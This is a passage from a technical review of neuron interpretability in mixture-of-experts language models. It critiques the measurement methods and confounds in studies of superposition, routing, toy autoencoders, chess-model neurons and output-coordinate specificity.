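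The base rate matters just as much for descriptions of whole experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering yes scores 0.67 when half of the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15 percent are. Herbst and colleagues used an even split and reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. Lasy and colleagues applied the same description method to two models with 15 percent positive passages and got average scores of 0.38 and 0.31. They also used a stricter scoring prompt and less extreme passages, so the base rate explains only part of the difference.

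Descriptions of neurons need a similar correction, because a vague description can fit many of them. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, score each unit's own description, r, and a description borrowed from another unit in the same layer, q. They then report

specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q).

If a unit's own description scores 0.60 and a description borrowed from another unit scores 0.20, specificity is 0.50. In an expert model, the borrowed description should come from the same expert. Otherwise "mathematical notation" might seem specific to one neuron when it fits everything the expert receives.

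### Inputs that never reach the neuron

As in the converted dense layer, a neuron can look monosemantic because the router does not send it the inputs that would show otherwise. Suppose a neuron responds to both LaTeX and German, and an experimenter tests it on a sample of 1,000 LaTeX tokens, 1,000 German tokens and 8,000 others. The router sends the neuron's expert 800 of the LaTeX tokens, none of the German tokens and some of the others. The neuron's score as a LaTeX detector then depends on which tokens the experimenter counts.

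| Tokens in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those routed to the expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All tokens, with the neuron at zero when its expert is inactive | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All tokens, sent through the expert regardless of the router | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The middle row shows what the neuron does in the working model. The router raises this score by keeping German out and lowers it by sending some LaTeX tokens elsewhere. The last row describes the neuron's weights without routing. A large drop from the middle row to the last means that the neuron's apparent purity depends on routing.

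For the last test, the experimenter records the vector that enters the layer for each token during an ordinary run. The experimenter then runs every vector through every expert and stores the activations without passing them to later layers. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) uses a related intervention, changing which experts run while keeping their input the same, but it measures the effect on the model's output.

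The expert was not trained on the withheld tokens, so nothing discouraged the neuron from firing on German. Its response to German may therefore be accidental, and it has no effect on the model's output. Tokens that narrowly missed selection make a fairer test because they are more like the expert's training tokens. An expert with random weights can show how much a neuron would respond to unfamiliar tokens by accident. If a trained neuron is no more selective than a neuron in the random expert, its response to withheld tokens reveals little about what it learned.

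How much the router can hide depends on how varied each expert's tokens are. Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert can have very different features. One expert was active on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on herbs and spices. Another handled medical conditions and electronic components.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that, besides the low interference between such features, load balancing may cause this mixing when training batches are small. If most of a batch is about one subject, the router has to spread that subject over many experts, and each expert ends up with pieces of several subjects.

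A neuron in such an expert still receives unrelated inputs, so routing hides less polysemanticity than it would if each expert handled one subject. But preprocessor directives are easy to distinguish from spices, and the inputs most likely to wrongly activate a neuron that detects directives, such as other kinds of code, may have gone to different experts. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert can represent unrelated features cleanly, so their findings are compatible with monosemantic neurons.

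Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, also find that single experts are polysemantic, but report that paths, the sequences of experts across layers, are not. They followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through nine layers of gpt-oss-20b, recording the top-ranked expert in each layer. Tokens that followed the same path had similar meanings. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path.

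Dividing tokens more finely can make the groups look cleaner. A model with 32 experts in each of nine layers has about 35 trillion possible paths, far more than there were tokens. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping tokens equally finely in three ways, using the part of the token's vector that the router can read, the part it cannot, and the whole vector. At least 95 percent of the groups were interpretable in every case, so interpretability alone could not distinguish paths from the alternatives.

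The groups did differ in variety. Samples of ten tokens averaged 4.3 distinct tokens when the grouping used the part that the router reads, but only 1.1 when it used the rest. This is better evidence that routing follows meaning, since groups based on the rest mostly repeated a single token. Neither this study nor Lasy and colleagues' measured how many features each neuron responds to, so the result is not evidence about neurons.

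### Neurons and output coordinates

A layer's output coordinates, unlike its neurons, are the entries of the vector that the layer adds to the token's vector, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. In an expert layer, all the selected experts add to the same coordinates. The activation function encourages features to align with neurons, but no such function is applied to the outputs.

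The two can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Herbst and colleagues studied neurons, and their results favoured expert models, while Mankash and colleagues studied output coordinates and found standard expert models less readable than dense ones. These results do not contradict each other, and neither can replace the other.

A random rotation tests whether a set of axes has any special meaning. The experimenter multiplies each activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. The rotated vectors contain the same information, but each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. The original axes are special if their coordinates are easier to interpret than the rotated ones. Equal interpretability scores, even high ones, mean that the original coordinates are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

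Gurnee and colleagues made a similar check on neurons that detect compound words. They compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best coordinates after random mixing, averaged over five random matrices, and found that the neurons were better predictors. The rotation also helps with the biases described earlier, because the original and rotated versions have the same number of candidates and the same tokens.

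In an expert layer, the experimenter has to rotate each expert's neurons separately. Rotating the whole layer would mix active neurons with silent ones and make nearly every new coordinate non-zero on every token. The original neurons would then look better than the rotated coordinates only because the router sets many of them to zero. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should rotate the wide dense control in blocks the same size as an expert.

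### Overlap between features

Measures of superposition do not show whether features align with neurons. Let the columns of a matrix W be the directions of a model's features. The matrix WᵀW then contains every feature's squared length and its overlap with every other feature. Rotating all the directions with an orthogonal matrix Q gives

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW.

The rotation leaves the overlaps unchanged, but it can make every monosemantic neuron polysemantic, as the 45-degree rotation did in the two-neuron example with LaTeX and German.

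Any score that depends only on WᵀW has this limitation, including the number of features per dimension that Chaudhari and colleagues report. A lower value may mean that the model has more room to give features their own neurons, but not that it has done so. In a toy model, where the features are known, Jermyn and colleagues' score can directly test whether features align with neurons. In a language model, researchers have to test this with single-neuron probes and descriptions, using a rotation as the control.

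### A checklist for the measurement

- Say whether the score describes neurons, output coordinates or overlap between features.
- Use the same text, concepts and describing model for every network.
- Choose neurons, experts and layers on one set of text, and score them on another.
- Search equally many units in each model, and repeat the search with shuffled labels.
- Report the average over randomly chosen neurons alongside the best neuron for each concept.
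- Give the always-yes score next to every F1, and the borrowed-description score next to every description score.
- Test expert neurons on all tokens, once with inactive experts set to zero and once with the router bypassed.
- Compare the neurons with a random rotation inside each expert, and inside equal blocks of the dense layer.

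## Toy autoencoders with equal total capacity

Chaudhari and colleagues compared dense and expert models of equal total size on artificial data, where every feature is known. They found less superposition in the expert models, which extra capacity cannot explain. But the expert models also seem to represent fewer features, which lowers superposition with or without a router.

### The models

The starting point is the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The dense model compresses the input into m hidden dimensions and then tries to recover it:

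h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the expert model, each expert e is a small autoencoder with its own matrix Wᵉ and bias bᵉ. The router picks k experts based on x and rescales their weights wₑ to sum to one. The output is

x′ = Σₑ wₑ ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ).

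The main comparison used no load-balancing loss.

No activation function acts on h, so the hidden dimensions are not neurons in the usual sense. Because the router takes x rather than h as input, rotating the directions inside an expert doesn't change the model's output. Training therefore doesn't favor aligning features with single hidden units in any expert with two or more dimensions. The experiment can measure superposition, but not whether single neurons are monosemantic, which Herbst and colleagues later tested in language models. Here, a "monosemantic" feature is one whose direction hardly overlaps with any other feature's.

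### Twenty dimensions, divided four ways

The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The last column of the table gives the number of weights and biases, including the router's.

| Model | Total dimensions | Dimensions used per input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 20 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts of 5, k = 1 | 20 | 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts of 2, k = 2 | 20 | 4 | 4,000 |
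| 20 experts of 1, k = 5 | 20 | 5 | 6,000 |

At almost every sparsity level, the dense model had the most features per dimension, and the score fell with each increase in the number of experts, as the paper's headline suggests. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every sparsity level, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Only the matrices W have the same total number of parameters across models, although the paper describes the models as having equal total parameters. Each expert also has its own 100 biases and the router needs 100 weights per expert, so the largest expert model has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense one. The router also receives all 100 features before any compression, and its choice of experts can carry information to the output that the hidden dimensions do not. Both advantages grow with the number of experts,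 and either could help explain why the loss gap narrows.

Chaudhari and colleagues call the gap of 0.03 to 0.08 negligible, but they give no baseline, and their loss plot uses a log scale. A model that ignores a feature and always outputs its average has an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4 on that feature, where p = 1 − S is the chance that the feature is present. At p = 0.05, this baseline error is 0.016 per feature, or 1.6 over all 100. If the paper's losses are sums over features, the gap is 2 to 5 percent of the baseline error at p = 0.05 and 9 to 24 percent at p = 0.01, and the latter is hard to call negligible. If the gap is instead a difference in natural logarithms, the expert models' loss is 3 to 8 percent higher.

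### What the score counts

To measure superposition in the dense model, Elhage and colleagues used the sum of squared weights, ‖W‖². A feature that the model represents has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has a length of about 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by m gives features per dimension. For expert models, Chaudhari and colleagues extended this to

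(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖²/m,

where m is now the number of dimensions in one expert.

The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average weight after the rescaling. These descriptions are incompatible because the probabilities sum to k, the number of experts the router picks per input, while the average weights sum to 1. If the experts are used evenly, the probability is k/E and the average weight is 1/E, so the score is smaller by a factor of k under the weight definition. Since k rises from 1 to 2 to 5 across the three expert models, the weight definition alone could make the score fall.

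The weight definition may still correct for a real overcount. Suppose five experts each have a weight of 0.2 and only one of them represents a given feature. To reproduce the feature at full strength, that expert must offset the factor of 0.2. The squared length of the feature's direction must therefore be about 5, so the sum of squared weights counts one feature as about five.

The table applies both definitions to a hypothetical case in which every model represents 30 features, each in one expert, and uses its experts evenly. The true ratio is always 30/20 = 1.5.

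| Model | Usage probability, squared length 1 | Average weight, squared length 1 | Usage probability, squared length k | Average weight, squared length k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts, k = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 experts, k = 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 experts, k = 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The same 30 features can produce a flat, falling or rising trend, depending on the definition and on how the trained weights compensate. The December 2025 revision keeps both descriptions of pₑ, so it is unclear from the text which one produced the published curves. The code is public, and a reanalysis would need to check how it computes pₑ and the lengths of the trained directions. Until then, the trend across the three expert models is weak evidence that more experts mean less superposition. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model is safer, because the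 two definitions agree when k is 1.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, note that the original score was never meant as a general measure of superposition, and that multiplying the weights by a constant changes it arbitrarily. On the weights of 100 dense toy models, its correlation with superposition was still 0.99, but it becomes unreliable when a router rescales the outputs. Bereska and colleagues propose calculating the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activity, which does not depend on overall scale.

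### Less interference, or fewer features?

With k at 1 and even use of the experts, the score is the number of represented features divided by 20, with a feature counted twice if two experts represent it. The dense model's score also has 20 in the denominator. A lower score for the four-expert model therefore means that it represents fewer features, unless the router favors experts that represent fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the expert models represent the same number of features more monosemantically, because at equal total size, the same number of features would give the same number of features per dimension.

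A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. It used 20 features of steadily declining importance, each present 10 percent of the time. Both models had six hidden dimensions in total, which the expert model split among three experts. The dense model represented ten features and the expert model eight. The first version of the paper called these numbers roughly the same. The revision says that dense models represent more features than they have dimensions, while expert models stop near their total number of dimensions, though another passage in the revision still describes the numbers as similar.

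At this scale, having two fewer features could by itself greatly reduce interference. For r directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the smallest possible average of a feature's summed squared overlaps with all the others is r/m − 1. This minimum is 0.67 for ten features in six dimensions and 0.33 for eight, so dropping two features could halve the interference in a dense model, without any routing. Dividing the eight features among three experts, as three, three and two, raises the minimum slightly, to 0.375. These are lower bounds for directions of equal length, and the trained models need not reach them.

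Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to the router instead, because with routing each feature competes for space only with the other features in its expert. They argue that this reduces the pressure towards superposition, though they acknowledge that the overall ratio of features to parameters stays constant.

That concession matters more than they acknowledge. Splitting 24 features in 20 dimensions among four experts, each with six features in five dimensions, cuts the number of features that could interfere with a given one from 23 to 5. But the minimum squared overlap per pair rises from 0.0087 to 0.04, so the total for each feature is 0.2 in both cases. If all the features occur independently and equally often, the expected interference is also the same.

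Elhage and colleagues found that dense toy models also sort their features into groups at right angles to one another, so the groups don't interfere. A block pattern in the overlaps is therefore not a sign of routing either. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that every weight matrix that uses its full capacity has this block structure, although a single large block also counts.

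#### Narrowness as an explanation

Experts are narrow, and narrow layers may leave out more features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the same dense autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of near-zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider models represented more features, and sufficiently wide ones represented all of them. The number of features per dimension peaked near the width at which the model began to represent every feature.

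Below that point, making the model narrower lowers the number of features per dimension, so a dense model with five dimensions might score lower than one with 20, as the four-expert model did. The loss also changes only slowly with width in this range, because most of it comes from features the model leaves out. A small loss gap is therefore poor evidence that two models represent the same number of features.

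It is uncertain how far this applies to 100 features. Guo and colleagues estimate that the critical width is proportional to a·ln(n/a), where a is the average number of active features, but they derived this for very large models, and the constant is only known to be of order one. Elhage and colleagues, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, which leaves the ratio of features to dimensions unchanged.

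Chaudhari and colleagues trained the wide dense and large expert models from the four-model design, but neither of the small ones. Training a dense model with five dimensions on the same data would help show whether narrowness explains the gap. If that model had as few features per dimension as the four-expert model, narrowness would be a sufficient explanation.

Another useful control is a dense model with a penalty on its hidden activity. Elhage and colleagues report that such a penalty easily removes superposition in their toy models but raises the loss, because it eliminates the less important features. The expert models also show less superposition and slightly worse reconstruction. An experimenter could adjust the penalty until the dense model's loss matched the expert model's, and then compare the number of features and their overlaps.

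The data may also put routing at a disadvantage, because features in these experiments occur independently and the router has no groups to find. In text, features of German mostly occur with one another and seldom with features of LaTeX. When an input contains several unrelated features and only one expert runs, the features held by other experts are lost. Chaudhari and colleagues list independent features among their limitations, along with simple experts, a fixed k and a task that only requires reconstruction, and say their methods do not scale naturally to larger models.

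### The effect of the router's starting weights

One set of experiments varied the routing while keeping the model's size fixed. In a model with two features and three one-dimensional experts, the starting weights determined how the router divided the inputs. The loss was 0.08 when the router sent every input to one expert, but 0.025 when it sent inputs with only the first feature to one expert, inputs with only the second to another, and inputs with both to the third.

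Chaudhari and colleagues then trained models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each. They initialized the router in two ways and trained 100 models with each. In the first, the router began with ordinary random weights. In the second, they assigned each expert its own set of features and set its router weights to one for those features and zero for all others.

| | Random start | Assigned features |
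|---|---|---|
| Experts with no monosemantic feature (of 1,000) | 461 | 335 |
| Experts with one | 387 | 382 |
| Experts with two or more | 152 | 283 |
| Monosemantic features per model | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Assigning features raised the number of monosemantic features by 44 percent, with no change in total or active dimensions. This is the paper's best evidence that routing itself affects superposition, but the published results do not show whether the two schemes also differed in loss or in how many features they represented.

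Both numbers are low compared with a dense model's. Ten experts of ten dimensions have 100 dimensions in total, one for every feature. A dense layer of that size can give all 100 features directions at right angles and reproduce every input exactly. The expert models here have much more superposition than a dense model of equal total size needs, because only ten dimensions are available for any one input.

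The router may not have learned anything in these experiments. They use k = 1, so only one expert is chosen, and rescaling sets that expert's weight to exactly one whatever its score was. A slight change to the router's weights then either leaves the output unchanged or abruptly switches to another expert, so the reconstruction loss gives the router no gradient. If the code follows the published equations, the router keeps its starting weights throughout training.

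With assigned features, whenever the only active features were ones that an expert represented monosemantically, the router chose that expert 100 percent of the time. A router that did not change during training would produce the same result. If so, the experts adapted to a fixed division of the inputs, and the agreement between routing and representation is not evidence that the two developed together. The four-expert model in the main comparison would then also be a test of fixed rather than learned routing.

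### Vanishing phase changes

In the other main experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the active dimensions fixed and added experts, so total capacity grew. They were looking for the sharp transitions, or phase changes, that Elhage and colleagues had found in very small dense models. A dense model with two features and one hidden dimension has three sensible options: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or keep both and point them in opposite directions. The best option switches abruptly as the features become rarer or one becomes more important.

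Chaudhari and colleagues repeated this with up to three experts, one active per input. They varied the sparsity and the importance of the last feature, trained ten models for each combination and kept the one with the lowest loss. The dense models showed the expected sharp boundaries. Most of the expert models showed gradual or mixed transitions instead, and one expert tended to specialize in the most important feature. They conclude that thinking of an expert model as a collection of dense ones is misleading, since each expert learns from only part of the data.

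Capacity could explain much of this.

| Features | Dimensions per expert | Total with two experts | Result with two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | No clear phase change |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Mostly sharp, though mixed, at sparsity 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | No clear phase change |

Of the three two-expert models, only the one with fewer total dimensions than features kept a mostly sharp boundary. In the other two cases, a dense layer of the same total size could represent every feature exactly at any sparsity and importance, and would have no phase change either. Chaudhari and colleagues say that in the two-feature case the expert model keeps the last feature "because it has the capacity".

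This experiment is closer than the main one to the argument of Elhage and colleagues, which assumes extra neurons rather than a fixed number divided into blocks. But an experiment with extra neurons needs a wide dense control, and the phase diagrams have none. The paper is also inconsistent about load balancing, mentioning a balancing loss in its description of the diagrams but stating in its list of limitations that there was none. With k at 1, such a loss might be the only thing that trained the router.

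### A monosemantic expert model on paper

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a theoretical expert model without superposition. Suppose that no input has more than *a* active features. The model has one expert for every possible set of *a* features, and each expert has one dimension per feature in its set. The router sends each input to an expert whose set contains the input's active features, and that expert reproduces them without interference.

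A linear router can do this. With two active features, each expert's score can be the sum of the two features it covers, so the expert that covers both active features always scores highest. But the model needs an expert for every pair of features. With 20 features, there are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, so it needs 190 experts and 380 dimensions, and each feature has a copy in 19 experts. With three active features, it needs 1,140 experts and 3,420 dimensions.

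A dense layer with 20 dimensions would give every feature its own direction, however many features are active. The construction therefore avoids superposition by using 19 times the capacity that a dense layer needs. The constructed model reproduces its input exactly, so it matches only dense models that also do so, although the paper presents it as an expert equivalent of any dense model under the sparsity limit.

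The paper's equations allow a much smaller solution to the same task. Each of the 20 features gets a one-dimensional expert, and the router picks two. If the router's weights are small, the two chosen experts get weights close to one half, and a squared length of 2 restores each feature to full strength. Like the dense layer, this model has 20 dimensions in total and no superposition. The router reduces the dimensions used per input from 20 to two, whereas a dense layer with two dimensions would have to drop most of the features or let them overlap.

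## Small models trained for the comparison

Toy autoencoders have known features but no neurons in the usual sense. Language models trained on chess games have ordinary neurons, and many of the features they need are known too, because the moves determine the position on the board. Yang and colleagues used such models to compare dense and expert layers, and also widened a dense model without adding a router.

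### Two scores based on the chessboard

The chess models are trained on games written as text and learn to predict the next character. The text lists moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", but never shows the board, so a model has to infer the position from the moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the position with 768 yes-or-no properties such as "white knight on f3", one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. It also introduces two scores for sparse autoencoders. Yang and colleagues applied these scores to neurons.

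Coverage measures how well single units detect single properties. A unit counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For each property g, the score takes the best F1 over all units i and over ten values of t from 0 to 0.9, and then averages over the properties:

coverage = (1/768) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(i, t, g).

Reconstruction measures how well the units together reveal the board. For each unit, the experimenter uses one set of 1,000 games to find every property the unit predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, a property counts as present whenever any unit that predicts it is on. The score is the average F1 of the resulting boards.

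Karvonen and colleagues found that a linear probe, which can combine all the dimensions of a model's vector, scored 0.98 on both measures. The best sparse autoencoder scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, and one trained on a model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01. A trained model's vector therefore encodes nearly the whole board, and low coverage means few single units line up with single properties.

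Both scores can be high in a layer full of polysemantic neurons. Coverage depends only on the best neuron for each property, and reconstruction can use neurons that each predict many properties. For example, a neuron that fires only in the starting position has perfect precision for all 32 pieces.

Extra units also raise both scores without a router. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 units that were equally good by older measures, but the larger ones scored higher on coverage and reconstruction. They took this as evidence that the new scores detect real improvements. In a comparison of expert and dense models, this effect of size gives the model with more neurons an advantage.

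Routing, by contrast, can lower coverage, because Yang and colleagues set a neuron to zero when the router does not select its expert. Suppose the router selects two of eight experts for each token, uses all eight equally often, and chooses independently of where the white king stands. A neuron can then fire on at most a quarter of the positions with the king on g1, so even with perfect precision its F1 is at most 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4. With one expert per token the ceiling is 0.22, and with four it is 0.67. Reconstruction has no such ceiling, because neurons in different experts can each detect the king on their own share of the positions.

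### Widening the dense chess model

Yang and colleagues used eight-layer chess models throughout and scored the neurons in the sixth layer. In the width study, the number of neurons per layer was the residual width d times a multiplier. In one series of dense models, the multiplier stayed at 4 and d increased, giving 256 to 2,048 neurons per layer. In the other, d stayed at 512 and the multiplier increased from 2 to 16, giving 1,024 to 8,192.

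Coverage rose in both series, and increasing the multiplier raised it more for a given model size. The model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. A dense model with 2,048 neurons and a sparse autoencoder of 4,096 units reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters.

The second series holds the residual width fixed, but the search for the best neuron covered eight times as many candidates in the widest model as in the narrowest. Scoring random samples of 1,024 neurons from each model would show how much of the rise comes from having more candidates.

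In a second study, again without a router, Yang and colleagues reduced the number of neurons active on each token by either replacing GELU with ReLU or keeping only the strongest activations. Coverage usually improved, especially in larger models, though the sparsest settings were not always the best.

### Dense and expert models with equal active parameters

In the main comparison, every model had the same number of active parameters. Switch is a standard expert model with GELU neurons. MoE-X uses ReLU neurons and a router that favours experts with few active neurons. GEGLU and SoLU are activation functions that other researchers had proposed as more interpretable.

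The comparison also included two designs with very many experts. In PEER, each expert is a single neuron. Monet (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) builds each expert from two interchangeable parts. HD and VD are two ways of dividing an expert into those parts.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
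| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet-HD | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet-VD | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

Switch beats the dense GELU model on both scores at almost the same loss, so a difference in performance does not explain the gap. Switch's coverage of 0.424 is slightly above the ceiling of 0.4, which means its router either responds to the position or uses some experts more than others.

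The Switch and MoE-X layers have 16,384 neurons, while the dense GELU layer has 4,096, and no dense model in the table has 16,384. A dense control of that width would need 134 million feed-forward weights, about as many as the expert models Yang and colleagues had already trained have.

The dense model's coverage of 0.53 in the width study looks like a possible substitute. It is higher than the coverage of every expert model in the table, even though the dense model has only half as many neurons as Switch. If the settings were the same, width alone could more than explain the gap in coverage.

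But the settings may well have differed. The dense baseline in the table has the same dimensions as a model in the width study, with d = 512 and a multiplier of 8. If the settings were identical, doubling the neurons once would have raised coverage from 0.356 to 0.53. The paper does not give the length of training for the width study, and it gives the length for the main comparison as 60,000 steps in the text but 600,000 in the appendix. In another run, coverage kept rising after the loss had levelled off, so a longer run could explain much of the difference. The 0.53 is therefore a good reason to train the missing control under the table's settings, but it cannot replace that control.

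Yang and colleagues also compared models at three active sizes. The dense models had 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 neurons, and the expert models used one, two or four of eight experts. MoE-X led at each size. The expert models always had 16,384 neurons in total, so the dense models had an eighth, a quarter and half as many neurons as their expert counterparts.

Scores rose with size in this comparison. The larger expert models had the same total number of neurons as the smaller ones but routed less sparsely. If the trend also holds among the expert models, it counts against the expectation of Herbst and colleagues that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic. The evidence is confounded, however, because using more experts per token also raises the maximum possible coverage and lets each expert learn from more text.

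Monet and PEER scored below the dense GELU model on both measures, so having a router and many experts is not enough to outscore a dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is the way these designs choose experts. Each expert's score combines two partial scores, each shared with many other experts, so the router cannot raise one expert's score without affecting others.

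### Separating sparsity and training from routing

MoE-X differs from Switch in its activation function, its router and possibly its training, so its lead over the dense model is not simply an effect of routing. Its router estimates how many neurons in each expert would be positive without computing them all. It treats an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions, one for each dimension of the token's vector. A neuron's input is then also normally distributed, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that depend on the token. The expected share of positive neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the router picks the experts with the lowest expected share.

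Yang and colleagues tested the activation function and the router separately. Together with the two dense models, their results allow a comparison of GELU and ReLU with and without experts. Each cell gives coverage, then reconstruction.

| | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 / 0.608 | 0.312 / 0.581 |
| Experts, standard router | 0.424 / 0.734 | 0.418 / 0.829 |
| Experts, sparsity-aware router | 0.404 / 0.740 | 0.428 / 0.840 |

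ReLU lowered both reconstruction and coverage in the dense model, contrary to the usual pattern in the earlier sparsity study. With experts and a standard router, it raised reconstruction by 0.095 and slightly lowered coverage. Activation sparsity alone therefore does not explain why the expert models score higher. It seems to help reconstruction only when combined with experts, although the extra neurons could be the reason.

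With ReLU, the sparsity-aware router reduced the number of active neurons per token from about 313 to 166 but raised each score by only about 0.01. The paper reports one score per model, without repeated seeds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Training matters much more. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, a method called upcycling, to make up for each expert learning from fewer tokens. To check the effect of upcycling, they also trained MoE-X from scratch and continued training the dense model for the same number of steps.

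| | Dense | Dense, continued training | MoE-X from scratch | MoE-X, upcycled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.356 | 0.377 | 0.398 | 0.428 |
| Reconstruction | 0.608 | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.840 |

The upcycled model leads the original dense model by 0.232 on reconstruction, but leads the dense model with continued training by 0.166. Extra training therefore accounts for about 28 percent of the reconstruction gap with the original model, and for a similar share of the coverage gap. Without upcycling, MoE-X leads the original dense model by 0.049 on reconstruction and falls behind the dense model with continued training.

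Upcycling raised MoE-X's reconstruction score by 0.183 without changing its router or number of neurons. That gain is larger than the 0.126 gap between Switch and the dense GELU model. A wide dense control for MoE-X would therefore also need to be initialized from a trained model. The paper does not specify whether Switch was initialized this way. Switch still scores 0.047 higher on coverage and 0.060 higher on reconstruction than the dense model with continued training, so extra training cannot explain its whole advantage.

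Yang and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. A language model described 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then tried to recognize text that activated them. Choosing neurons at random removes the advantage of having more candidates. The smaller MoE-X model did as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. But the two MoE-X models had 180 and 555 million active parameters, while the dense models had 124 and 354 million. The comparison therefore controlled for neither active nor total size.

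### Experts that share outputs and experts that do not

Mankash and colleagues found no benefit from standard expert layers when they scored output coordinates instead of neurons. They trained three kinds of language model on 10 billion tokens of science and code each. All had 19 layers and a residual width of 768. In a standard expert layer, every selected expert adds to all 768 output coordinates. In their own design, Mixture of Wide Experts, each of 768 experts reads the whole vector but writes to only one coordinate, which no other expert writes to.

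| | Dense | Standard expert | Mixture of Wide Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 363.7 million | 274.2 million |
| Multiply-add operations per token | 133.2 million | 137.8 million | 133.4 million |
| Total neurons per layer | 455 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Active neurons per layer | 455 | 304 | 304 |
| Evaluation loss | 2.452 | 2.220 | 2.417 |
| Fit of a coordinate's own description | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
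| Fit of a borrowed description | 0.317 | 0.495 | 0.162 |
| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after a random rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

The dense layer is unusually narrow, with fewer neurons than residual dimensions. It has to be this narrow to match the expert layers in computation, because their routers use so many operations. With 768 experts, the router takes about 590,000 operations per layer, almost half of the feed-forward computation in the standard expert model.

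Mankash and colleagues scored 100 coordinates in each layer. For each coordinate, a language model wrote a description from the 20 passages that activated it most, then rated how well the description fitted the next 20. Descriptions for the standard expert model fitted their own coordinates best of all, but fitted other coordinates almost as well. More than half of the passages that most activated these coordinates were code, so a vague description of code suited many of them.

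The standard expert model has 3.5 times as many parameters as the dense one and 13.5 times as many neurons per layer, but its specificity was lower by 0.107 (95 percent confidence interval 0.031 to 0.184). In a smaller pair of models, with ten layers and a residual width of 512, the dense model again scored higher, at 0.388 compared with 0.193 for the standard expert model, based on 100 coordinates from one layer.

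The rotation controls make the difference between the two models harder to attribute to an effect of routing on polysemanticity. Neither model's coordinates were more specific than random directions in the same space, so neither model had meaningful output axes. The difference probably reflects how often each model's strongest activations fell on the same broad kind of text. The standard expert model also reached a much lower loss and may have represented more features.

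Giving each expert its own coordinate did make the axes meaningful. Specificity rose to 0.523, then fell to 0.384 after a random rotation. Each of these coordinates is zero unless the router picks its expert, which happens for about 5 percent of tokens. The rotation destroys that sparsity, so the drop doesn't show whether the original axes also align better with features.

Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each kind but scored the coordinates of only one of each, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between layers and coordinates, not between training runs. They did not score the 455 or 6,144 hidden neurons.

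#### A task with known causes

A smaller experiment by Mankash and colleagues shows how a router can learn the right distinctions without affecting the output axes. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which made certain bits likely to be on in a 256-bit input and in a separate 128-bit target. The model had to predict the target from the input. The expert models had 32 experts of eight neurons each and used four experts per example. The dense model had 32 neurons per layer, the same number that were active in the expert models.

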